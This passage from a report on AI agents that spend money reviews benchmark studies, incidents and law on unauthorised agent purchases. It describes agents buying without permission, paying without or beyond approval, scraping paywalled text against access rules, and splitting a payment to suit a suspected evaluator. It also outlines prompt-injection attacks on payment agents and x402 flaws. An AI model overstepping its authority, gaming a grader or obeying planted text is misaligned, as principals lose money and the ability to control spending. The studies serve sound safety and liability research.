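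The models rarely asked the shopper before buying, and when told that a product was a poor match for the shopper's taste, they still bought it 89% of the time. They were more careful when the product information didn't settle a concern the shopper had, such as fit. In these cases, nearly every model held off on buying when given the most cautious instruction, but with the most permissive one they bought about 40% of the time. In 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model had itself marked the evidence as missing or conflicting.

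Shimizu and colleagues reduced unauthorised purchases by turning each person's judgements into a short list of conditions, such as "confirm first" for items the shopper couldn't return, and adding it to the model's instructions. Without the list, models made between 39% and 87% of the purchases that the person hadn't authorised; with it, they made between 11% and 48%. But with the list, they also missed 36% of the purchases that people would have allowed, up from 15%.

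These figures are a better guide to the direction of each effect than to real shopping, because people were judging invented cases from someone else's profile and often disagreed. Some of the disagreement came from consistent differences between people, though. After learning from 30 to 40 of a person's judgements, simple statistical software could predict with a median accuracy of 79% whether that person would allow an automatic purchase. What it learned about someone's clothes shopping didn't carry over to hotel bookings, so a principal's answers about data lookups may not predict their answers about subscriptions well.

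#### When a task seems to allow more

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more generally whether agents overstep their instructions, in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had done so and built 286 tasks from them, in areas including finance and online shopping. Each task specifies what the user asked for, what counts as finishing, and which actions go too far. The agent is able to take the forbidden actions, but it can always finish without them. It can also question a simulated user, who doesn't volunteer information.

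Four models, in several configurations, exceeded their permission in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Letting them reason more made almost no difference. In matched tasks, they exceeded their permission more often under ordinary pressures, with no one trying to trick them (23.5%), than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, its software and the subject area. Asking may not have caused the difference, though, because agents may ask more often when the boundary is easier to see. The simulated user also refused every forbidden proposal, which real people don't do. In Yan's study, people had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under rules users had written themselves.

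#### Paying before approval

Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, tested four models on simulated banking work, with eight attempts at each of 50 tasks. In some tasks, the agent had to submit a payment for approval and wait for the answer. Nine of these tasks received a closer audit, which covered only the attempts in which the agent actually made the payment:

| Model | Attempts with a payment | Attempts that broke the approval rule | What went wrong |
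|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64 | 17 | 12 without approval, 5 above the approved amount |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63 | 13 | 8 without approval, 5 slightly below the approved amount |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 | 11 | All without approval |
| Grok 4.7 | 67 | 0 | None |

The task required these agents to get permission, so they didn't have to infer that they needed it. In one attempt, Gemini had approval to transfer only $43,650, but it transferred $51,800 after reading that a revised request was still pending. Grok never broke the rule, but it completed no more of the multi-turn tasks than Gemini and fewer than the other two agents.

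An agent can also make costly mistakes when it has permission to act. In a task about returned goods, all four models charged the customer twice for the same processing fees, in 27 of 32 attempts. They subtracted the fees from the refund and then collected them again as a separate charge, which left most of these customers $344.20 short. Each step looked reasonable, so a human who approved the two separately could easily have missed the error.

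Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 made no payment or budget errors in the test by Chen and colleagues, but all three broke approval rules at the bank. A company shouldn't assume that a model that buys data carefully will also wait for approval.

Test results may also differ from behaviour in real work because a model may suspect that it is being tested and try to do what it thinks the grader wants. In a development run, Gemini split one $204 credit into two payments because it thought "the evaluator" needed to see two, though this did no harm.

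### Meeting a paywall

None of these experiments isolates how an agent responds to an unexpected 402. The agents in *Agent Money Benchmark* paid through x402, but their client had already given them a budget for data. A direct test would give an agent a funded wallet and a task that doesn't mention spending, then record whether it paid, asked or stopped.

The nearest substitute is *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which gave 13 models a request with a link to a page they couldn't open. Paywalls were one of nine kinds of barrier, which also included dead links and login pages. The agent could look for a legitimate copy or another version elsewhere. If there was none, it was supposed to report the problem and, where only the user could unlock the page, ask for help. The test didn't score payment as a solution.

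On simulated websites, the models completed 89.4% of tasks without a barrier but only 43.7% of tasks with one. When no legitimate source existed, they properly reported this 58.0% of the time. Otherwise, they might answer from a page that merely looked like the right one, or keep searching until they ran out of steps. The researchers found that the models rarely asked the user for help, even when only the user could provide it.

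An agent that doesn't pay may still try to get the content. Some agents broke the websites' access rules, for example by ignoring limits on automated visitors or extracting text hidden behind a paywall. This happened in 11.0% of runs on the simulated sites and 17.7% of runs on recorded copies of real ones.

Adding the access rules and a reporting checklist to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's prompt reduced the share of runs in which it broke the rules from 11.0% to 8.3% and raised its success rate behind barriers from 57.8% to 70.7%. These results combine all the barriers, so they don't give a rate for paywalls alone.

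### Dishonest sellers

Chen and colleagues also included dishonest sellers, and nine of the 12 models fell for at least one of their tricks. Agents paid more than the listed price in 60 of the 343 cases where a seller quoted one. They paid again for data they had already bought in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked them to. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of the repeat charges it received, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine of its own.

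Sonnet passed every task that mainly tested budgeting but only seven of the 26 built around dishonest sellers. Staying within budget evidently takes a different skill from noticing that a charge is wrong.

In one task with a $0.024 budget, Opus and Sonnet had each spent $0.012 when a seller demanded a second payment for a company filing. Sonnet paid another $0.001. Opus refused and bought the filing from a different seller for $0.010. Sonnet spent $0.009 less than Opus but failed the task because it made a duplicate payment.

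A client who cared only about the total might prefer Sonnet's choice. But a seller who learns that an agent will pay twice has an incentive to ask for a third payment, and paying twice for a $40 purchase would be expensive. A spending cap wouldn't have stopped either payment, so the researchers recommend checking the agent's receipts before it pays.

Each model attempted each task only once, and BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, also runs the service through which the researchers accessed the models. The researchers estimate that models wasted between $21.0 and $70.8 of every $100. This estimate counts the whole cost of a failed payment task, including the cost of running the model, even if the only error was a duplicate charge of a tenth of a cent. It also counts part of the cost of weak research answers, so it doesn't measure how much money models lost to dishonest sellers.

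### Manipulated agents

An attacker can also try to mislead an agent about its task. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, tested 14 models by replaying the 4,371 attacks from a public contest. The contest offered cash prizes for making a simulated bank's payment agent send money to someone its policy didn't allow. Where the policy permitted some recipients and not others, the models paid a forbidden one in 140 of 76,842 runs, or about 0.2%.

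A few attacks worked much better than that average suggests. Two of 790 contest sessions accounted for half of the forbidden transfers, and many of the others involved forged receipts. Few attacks worked on several models. Of the 2,809 compared across models, 73 worked on at least one and only one worked on five. A low average is less reassuring than it seems because an attacker can resend a message that works.

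With Uchibeke's own authorisation software checking each transfer, no forbidden recipient received money in 69,297 runs. Agents still made 25,370 payments to permitted recipients.

#### Tests of AP2

AP2 protects the signed mandate, whose terms the merchant and payment provider can check, but not the agent's reasoning before signing. An attacker therefore has more to gain by influencing the agent at that stage. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes a working version of AP2's process for users who are present, built to test that process with prompt injection.

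*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) addresses the same weakness. According to a summary in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026), a merchant's text could steer the agent's choice of product while the signed transaction remained valid. A user who checks the cart would notice a wrong size or a high price, but would have much more trouble noticing that the agent had passed over a better product, because the cart shows only the one it chose.

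In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv (2026) examined version 0.2 of AP2 and built five demonstrations covering all eight threats that the analysis rated as high risk. Aviv also demonstrated ways to reduce these threats. The paper concludes that even when the signatures are valid, an agent may buy something the user didn't want if someone has manipulated what it read beforehand. Aviv used a purpose-built test system because no complete public AP2 service was available. The demonstrations show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed against a commercial shopping agent.

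### Flaws in x402 and who loses

Most of the known attacks on x402 itself hurt sellers. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, set out five rules, or "invariants", that a sound x402 payment should always satisfy, and looked for ways that a dishonest buyer could break them:

| Invariant | What it requires | Flaws that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment integrity | The seller delivers only if the buyer's payment to that seller is confirmed | The buyer gets the goods but the payment never completes |
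| Value consistency | The payment covers the price | The buyer runs up charges beyond what the seller can collect, or causes computing work that the price doesn't reflect |
| Context binding | An authorization works only for the item it was meant for | The buyer uses a payment for one item to get another at the same price |
| Authorization uniqueness | Each authorization pays for one request | The buyer gets several deliveries for one payment |
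| Execution conservation | Expensive work starts only once the payment is confirmed or the money is locked | The seller does work and then can't collect all the money for it |

The researchers tested official software libraries and one live service. In the worst cases, leakage (resources obtained without proper payment) reached 100%. Other companies had separately reported the duplicate-delivery problem in live systems. The researchers reported their findings to the affected developers and proposed fixes.

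The flaws come from different parts of the system. An x402 signature covers the amount and the payee but not the item, so sellers' software has to check that a payment matches the request, and some libraries didn't do this. Duplicate deliveries come from libraries that handle simultaneous requests badly, and a better library can prevent them. Sellers can avoid unpaid deliveries by waiting for the money to arrive before they hand over the result.

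Honest payers lose little directly from these flaws. Even when a seller delivers twice, the blockchain moves the money only once. But they may lose indirectly if sellers raise prices to cover theft. That risk is greatest for AI services that charge by the length of an answer, because a dishonest buyer can write requests that need much hidden reasoning but produce short answers. Ling and colleagues proved that no price based only on the visible answer can both be fair to honest buyers and limit this abuse.

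The signature doesn't identify the item bought, which could also hurt a payer in a dispute. If an agent paid for European price data and received American data, its signature would show only whom it had paid and how much. The researchers considered attacks by buyers, outside observers and those who control the order of blockchain transactions, but not by dishonest sellers, so their analysis doesn't cover the risk that a seller will overcharge or deliver bad data.

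### Real incidents

The best-known unauthorised purchase by an agent happened in February 2025, when Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's browser agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator ordered a dozen through Instacart for $31.43, including fees, without asking him. It was supposed to request confirmation before a purchase, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agent had failed to do so.

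Under the law of agency, the purchase would clearly be unauthorized. Finding a price doesn't require buying anything, so the purchase was neither part of the task nor incidental to it. A $50 spending limit would have allowed the order, but checkout software that checked for approval would have stopped it.

Publicly reported incidents are a poor guide to how often such incidents happen. Zhang and colleagues note that their 44 cases, which came from public sources in English, may reflect what people document and share rather than what agents usually do. A columnist will notice a $31 order of eggs, but hardly anyone would notice an extra $0.40 lookup or write about it.

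### What payment records show

x402 leaves a public record of every completed payment, which makes it much easier to measure than card purchases. Ling, who led the security analysis, also led a study of payments on the Base blockchain, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, covered a shorter and more recent period on the same network. For TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, counted payments on three networks. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* includes early figures for MPP, to which Visa contributed.

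| Source | What it covers | Payments | Total value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | x402 on Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | $0.32 |
| Hodge | x402 on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $0.26 |
| Jin and colleagues | x402 on Base, 30 days in mid-2026 | 11.64 million | $639,049 | $0.05 |
| Visa | MPP's first few weeks from mid-March 2026 | About 115,000 | About $25,000 | $0.22 |

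The number of payments greatly overstates real trade. Facilitators usually cover the blockchain fees, so someone can send money back and forth between their own wallets almost for free. Ling and colleagues traced the money and classed 21.2% of payments as fictitious because the money returned to the same wallet or moved in a closed loop. Another 63.8% went between linked wallets, such as wallets funded by the same source. Some of these may be ordinary internal transfers by companies that manage customers' wallets, but they aren't evidence of independent buyers.

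Only 15% of payments reached someone outside a known group of linked wallets. The researchers could show that $187,861 went to services listed in x402's main catalogue, and they couldn't rule out that as much as $20.3 million was genuine trade. The true value of genuine trade lies somewhere between those two figures.

Many of the advertised services also do little business. The catalogue listed 25,163 offers on Base, but they shared 811 payment addresses, and only 249 of those had ever earned $10 or more. When the researchers contacted 910 of the websites involved, 474 returned a working 402 demand.

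#### How much comes from agents

Most x402 volume does not come from AI agents, according to Hodge. Removing payments that looked unlike normal trade, such as those to sellers with fewer than ten buyers, left $25.6 million. Roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million of that (0.6% to 7.5%) appeared to come from agents.

The higher estimate counts any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The lower estimate counts only those payers that also kept this up for months and either appeared in a public register of agents or bought from more than one seller. Neither estimate would count an agent that bought the same $0.40 lookup every day, because its payments never vary. Hodge acknowledges that the method may miss such agents. The method could also wrongly count an ordinary script that pays varying amounts.

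#### What the records reveal about authority

A payment record shows which wallet paid, whom it paid, how much and when, but not whether the decision to pay came from a language model or a simple script, or what the principal had asked for. The record of the $0.40 lookup for the competitor report would be the same whether the principal had approved the payment, forbidden it or never heard of it.

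As Hodge writes, no human approves an x402 payment between the agent's signature and the transfer. But a person may have approved the purchase before the agent signed, as MetaMask's procedure requires, or set a budget weeks earlier. Neither the approval nor the budget would normally appear in the payment record, so the millions of x402 payments are not evidence that people have accepted unsupervised spending or that agents are spending without permission.

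Blockchain records are more informative when the principal's limit is also on the blockchain, because anyone can then compare each payment with the amount and payees the contract allowed. For most wallets, an investigator would also need the provider's private records, including the policy in force at the time, any approval and the agent's task. Even then, they would have to decide whether an instruction such as "write a report on our competitors" covered the purchase.

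## Who bears the loss when an agent overspends

A principal whose agent buys something without permission can ask the bank, the seller or the agent's provider for the money back. Whether any of them must refund it depends mostly on how the agent paid. Legislators wrote the payment rules with stolen and borrowed cards in mind. *The Next AI Frontier*, an October 2025 analysis by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that courts had yet to apply agency law to autonomous AI systems, so it is uncertain how the payment rules will work for AI agents.

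### US credit cards

Under the Truth in Lending Act, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2012) defines use as unauthorised if the user lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit from the purchase.

An agent that subscribes to a data service without asking may have no actual or implied authority but still have apparent authority, which depends on how things look to the seller. *Comment for 1026.12*, official guidance from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, covers the closest human case. If a cardholder lends a card to a relative or co-worker who exceeds their permission, the cardholder owes the full amount charged until the cardholder tells the issuer that this person may no longer use the card.

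The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied similar reasoning in *Towers World Airways Inc. v. PHH Aviation Systems Inc.* (1991). Towers gave a pilot a card to buy fuel for a leased jet when Towers executives were flying. The pilot also charged about $89,000 of fuel for chartered flights. Even if Towers had forbidden this, it had to pay, because the fuel sellers saw the same pilot, jet and card each time and couldn't have known that the passengers were different.

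The court left open whether lending a card for one purpose always creates apparent authority for others. It also relied on the industry's custom of giving pilots fuel cards, and no such custom exists yet for AI agents. An online seller may not know that an agent is involved. If it thinks the cardholder is placing the order, it has no belief about an agent's authority, so it isn't clear how a court would apply the apparent authority test.

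Towers also argued that the card issuer had known about the restriction. The court replied that an issuer can't be expected to tell numerous merchants about each cardholder's private limits. That reasoning is weaker for a modern payment token, which can carry an amount, a seller and an expiry date.

For online purchases, the cardholder usually owes either the full amount or nothing. According to the CFPB comment, an issuer can't charge the cardholder even the first $50 if someone without authority ordered over the internet using only the card's number and other printed details. The $50 cap therefore doesn't affect the $40 subscription.

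### US debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it had no actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. Unlike the credit card rule, this test doesn't consider apparent authority, which seems to favour the consumer. The large exception, under CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, is that a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave that person the card, code or other means of access. If that person exceeds their authority, the consumer is "fully liable" until the consumer notifies the bank.

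A consumer can get far more protection against a thief. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, sets out the limits for a stolen debit card:

| When the consumer reports the theft | Most the consumer can owe |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of it | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows the first unauthorised transfer | $500 |
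| After those 60 days | No limit on later transfers that an earlier report would have prevented |

A bank can't increase these amounts because the consumer was careless, for example by writing the PIN on the card. A theft victim who did that may therefore lose $50, while a careful consumer who gives an agent a debit card for one $0.40 lookup could owe everything the agent spends.

Regulation E protects only accounts used mainly for personal, family or household purposes. If the competitor report is for a company and the agent pays from the company's account, the company has to rely on its agreement with the bank. The credit card rules on unauthorised use do cover business cards, but a business that has at least ten employees with cards can agree with the issuer to accept higher liability.

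#### Whether an agent is a "person"

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so an AI agent isn't one. A bank could make two arguments that would leave the consumer with the loss. It could argue that the agent is the consumer's tool, so the consumer made the transfer, or that the relevant person is the company operating the agent, to which the consumer gave access.

The consumer has a better case if they never gave the agent access to the money. If an agent with permission to read email finds a debit card number there and uses it, the exception for people who were given access seems not to apply, but the bank could still argue that the agent was only a tool.

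The official comment on debit cards covers a person who obtained the means of access through fraud. The credit card comment also covers someone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. A dishonest seller who plants text that makes an agent buy a subscription might fit the credit card wording without having obtained the card, but is harder to fit into the debit card wording.

### The contract with the seller

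Even if the bank refunds the $40, the seller may claim that the principal has a subscription. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 of the Act lets two "electronic agents" form a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed its terms. According to the official commentary, the intention needed for a contract comes from the way people program and use the machines.

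The commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool and generally holds its user responsible for the results. One of its examples is a computer that orders stock when supplies run low. That computer stays within its programmed limits, but the agent with the subscription went beyond what its principal wanted. In 1999, the drafters thought software might one day act autonomously, and they left courts room to adapt the definition.

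Section 10 of the Act lets some buyers undo a mistaken order, but it is of little use when a buyer's own agent overspends. It protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 and gets no chance to correct it. A mistake by the buyer's own software doesn't qualify. The buyer must also return what they received without having benefited from it. According to the commentary, mere access to information can be a benefit, so a buyer of data would often fail this condition too.

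Another part of section 10 is more promising for the buyer. If the buyer and seller agreed on a procedure to detect errors, and only the buyer followed it, the buyer can avoid being bound by an error that the procedure would have caught. A signed mandate might serve as such a procedure if both sides had agreed to check it. But the provision covers errors in transmission, and a court might not count an agent's bad judgement as one. If the provision doesn't apply, the ordinary law of mistake does, and an honest seller had no reason to suspect anything was wrong.

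### Europe and the UK

Under UK and EU rules, payment providers must apply strong customer authentication when a user initiates an electronic payment (Freshfields, 2026). This usually means two independent checks, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For online payments, the EU rules also tie the approval to a specific amount and payee. If either changes, the approval is no longer valid, so a customer's approval of a €0.40 payment does not cover a €40 payment.

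A bank can skip the check for online payments of up to €30 until the payments since the last check exceed either €100 in total or five in number, depending on which limit the bank uses. For a series of equal payments to one payee, it can check only the first. An agent could therefore pay for a few €0.40 lookups without involving anyone, but a €40 subscription would normally need the customer's approval at the start.

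Authentication is separate from consent. The law firm Ashurst notes that under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with their payment provider. So if that agreement treats any payment signed with the agent's key as approved, the payer may have trouble disputing a purchase they never wanted.

The EU is also revising its payment law as a whole. The Fine Print (2026), a legal blog, reports that under the new rules, technical service providers that fail to support strong authentication will be liable for direct losses, up to the value of each affected transaction. A company that supplies a wallet or agent might count as such a provider. But the liability is for authentication failures, so it wouldn't cover losses from a properly authenticated purchase that the agent misjudged.

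#### What UK regulators have done

In March 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said it would consider changing payment regulation for AI agents, according to Payment Expert (2026). The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published in July, acknowledges that the current rules predate AI and asks whether those on consent, authentication and liability need updating. It also commits the government to replacing the detailed authentication rules with more flexible ones set by the FCA.

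In October, PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported that the FCA's planned framework would cover agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability. The FCA published its expectations in November. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA expects firms to establish what an agent may do and, given the liabilities, to consider whether to accept its payments at all. Regulated firms also remain responsible for AI systems they buy from others.

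None of this yet settles who pays when an agent is deceived. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from a UK security think tank, imagines a small business whose agent pays invoices below £1,000. A fraudster hides text in an invoice, and the agent sends the money to the fraudster's account. The business could try two routes to a refund:

- **Unauthorised payments.** The bank must refund a payment the customer didn't consent to. But UK law allows consent in advance, so the bank can argue that the business had already approved invoices of this size.
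- **Scam reimbursement.** Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse many victims who were tricked into making a transfer. But the rules refer to deceiving "a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived software.

If the agent overspends and there is no fraudster, only the first route is relevant. The business would have a stronger case if it had limited the agent to paying existing suppliers at verified bank details, because it would then not have consented to a payment to anyone else.

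### India's fixed ceilings

Indian rules limit some delegated payments. In 2022, the Reserve Bank of India raised the limit for recurring card payments without fresh authentication to ₹15,000 per payment, and it later set a higher limit for a few purposes such as insurance premiums. Customers must authenticate when they set up the recurring payments, and the card issuer must notify them at least 24 hours before each charge.

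UPI Circle, which India's instant-payment operator launched in 2024, lets one person pay from another's account. The account holder can approve each payment or preapprove up to ₹15,000 a month, with at most ₹5,000 per payment. The operator designed the system for relatives and employees, but an agent could work under similar limits.

A $40 charge is worth less than ₹5,000, so neither ceiling would stop it. For a card subscription, authentication at the start protects the customer better, because the agent couldn't complete it alone unless it also controlled the customer's phone or codes. A national ceiling mainly helps by limiting losses when people set no limit of their own.

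### Stablecoins

When a cardholder successfully disputes a charge, the card issuer usually refunds them first. The issuer can then recover the money from the seller through a chargeback unless the seller proves that the payment was authorised. Stablecoin transfers usually have no equivalent to a chargeback. The transfer can't be reversed on the blockchain, and a facilitator that checked the signature hasn't promised to refund a bad purchase, so the principal has to ask the seller for a refund or sue.

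Regulation E may not help either, because it covers accounts held by a financial institution. A person who keeps their own wallet key has no such institution. Someone whose wallet is held by a company has a better argument for coverage, but the question is unsettled. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed interpreting the regulation to cover stablecoins in January 2025, then withdrew the proposal in May.

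The UK government says stablecoins are not currently regulated for payment transactions. It plans to bring stablecoins issued in the UK under the payment rules, and may later include those from countries with comparable regulation. Other foreign stablecoins would stay outside those rules, so a UK principal's protection could depend on which dollar stablecoin the agent used.

### The $40 subscription, by payment method

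Suppose a US principal gives an agent a means of payment for research. The agent buys the $40 monthly subscription without asking, and the seller is honest. The likely results are:

| Paid with | Who probably bears the first $40 | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The cardholder | A finding that the agent lacked even apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit |
| Personal debit card | The account holder | Proof that they never gave the agent access, or had already told the bank to stop accepting its payments |
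| Company debit card | The company | Its agreement with the bank |
| Stablecoin | The wallet's owner | A voluntary refund, or a successful claim against the seller or the agent's provider |

In practice, card users may lose less than the table suggests. A credit card issuer can choose not to hold the cardholder liable, and then it doesn't have to investigate. Refunding $40 may cost the issuer less than disputing the claim. American Express went further in April 2026 with what The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* calls the first "agent purchase protection" from a card scheme.

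If the agent used the market-share figures and the principal kept the report, the principal has arguably benefited from the purchase, which weakens a claim under either set of US card rules. A principal who wants to dispute the charge should therefore do so before using the data.

Telling the card issuer that the agent may no longer use the card doesn't cancel the subscription, because the seller makes the renewal charges. The principal needs to cancel with the seller as well. With a personal debit card, the principal can also stop a recurring payment by telling the bank at least three business days before it is due. A stablecoin user is better off here because a standard x402 authorization works only once, so the seller can't collect the second $40 unless the wallet has also granted a token allowance.

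### How a record changes the evidence

If a card issuer wants to hold a cardholder liable, it must first investigate reasonably. The CFPB comment suggests looking at past purchases and asking what the cardholder knew about the user's authority. For an AI agent, the saved instruction, any request for approval and the answer would all be relevant. Their effect depends on what they show and who could see them:

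- **The principal approved "$40.00 a month".** This is strong evidence of actual authority, so the principal bears the cost. It also protects the seller against a chargeback.
- **The agent asked, got no answer and bought anyway.** The record shows that the agent had no permission for this purchase. It helps the principal most against the agent's provider, because the seller never saw the question.
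- **The principal had set a private $1 limit.** This too is evidence against the provider if its software was supposed to enforce the limit. It does little against a seller who didn't know about it.
- **The limit travelled with the payment.** A seller who can see a $1 limit can hardly claim to have believed that $40 was allowed. If the payment company enforces the limit, the charge fails and there is no loss to argue about.

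In *Towers*, the Second Circuit accepted that telling a seller about an agent's limits normally restricts the agent's apparent authority, but doubted whether this works as well for credit cards. With debit cards, the consumer may not recover the money from the bank even if the seller could see the limit, because the exception to the bank's liability depends on who gave the agent access. The limit could still support a claim against the seller.

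### Who should pay

The case for making the user bear the loss is that they chose the agent, gave it the money and receive whatever it buys. Only the user knows what they want, and a user who could always get a refund would have little reason to set a limit. This is persuasive when someone gives an agent a card and no instructions, but much less so when they set a $1 limit and the software didn't enforce it.

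The agent's provider is usually in the best position to prevent that error, because it can fix the software for everyone at once and see patterns that no single user can. But if users bear the losses, the provider has little incentive to prevent small ones. If 1% of a million users each lost $40, the total would be $400,000, but hardly any of them would sue. However, a provider liable for every unwanted purchase would probably make its agent ask about everything, which would bring back approval fatigue and waste the time of users who had given clear permission.

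The seller is often the party that can undo a purchase at the lowest cost. Cancelling an unused data subscription costs the seller little beyond the lost sale, and having to give refunds gives sellers a reason to make renewals obvious. But even an honest seller can't see the principal's instructions to the agent. If sellers had to pay for every misunderstanding, they would have more reason to block agents, and some online platforms have already restricted them, according to Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*.

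Payment companies can spread losses across many customers and, unlike most users, can refuse a charge before it happens. They already cover much card fraud. But they don't know whether a $40 subscription makes sense for a particular report, and they would pass the cost of refunds on to everyone through fees. Their responsibility is clearest when they let through a payment above a limit the customer had set with them.

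For ordinary overspending, the fairest default is probably to charge whoever disregarded a limit they had agreed to enforce or could plainly see. If nobody did, because the principal set no limit and the agent made a reasonable guess, the principal should bear a small loss, such as the cost of a mistaken $0.40 lookup. The subscription is harder to excuse as a reasonable guess, because it was outside the task and the agent could have asked, so the provider has a weaker case for making the principal pay for it. US card law doesn't currently make this distinction, and a principal who wants the provider to pay will usually have to rely on the provider's terms or a separate legal claim.
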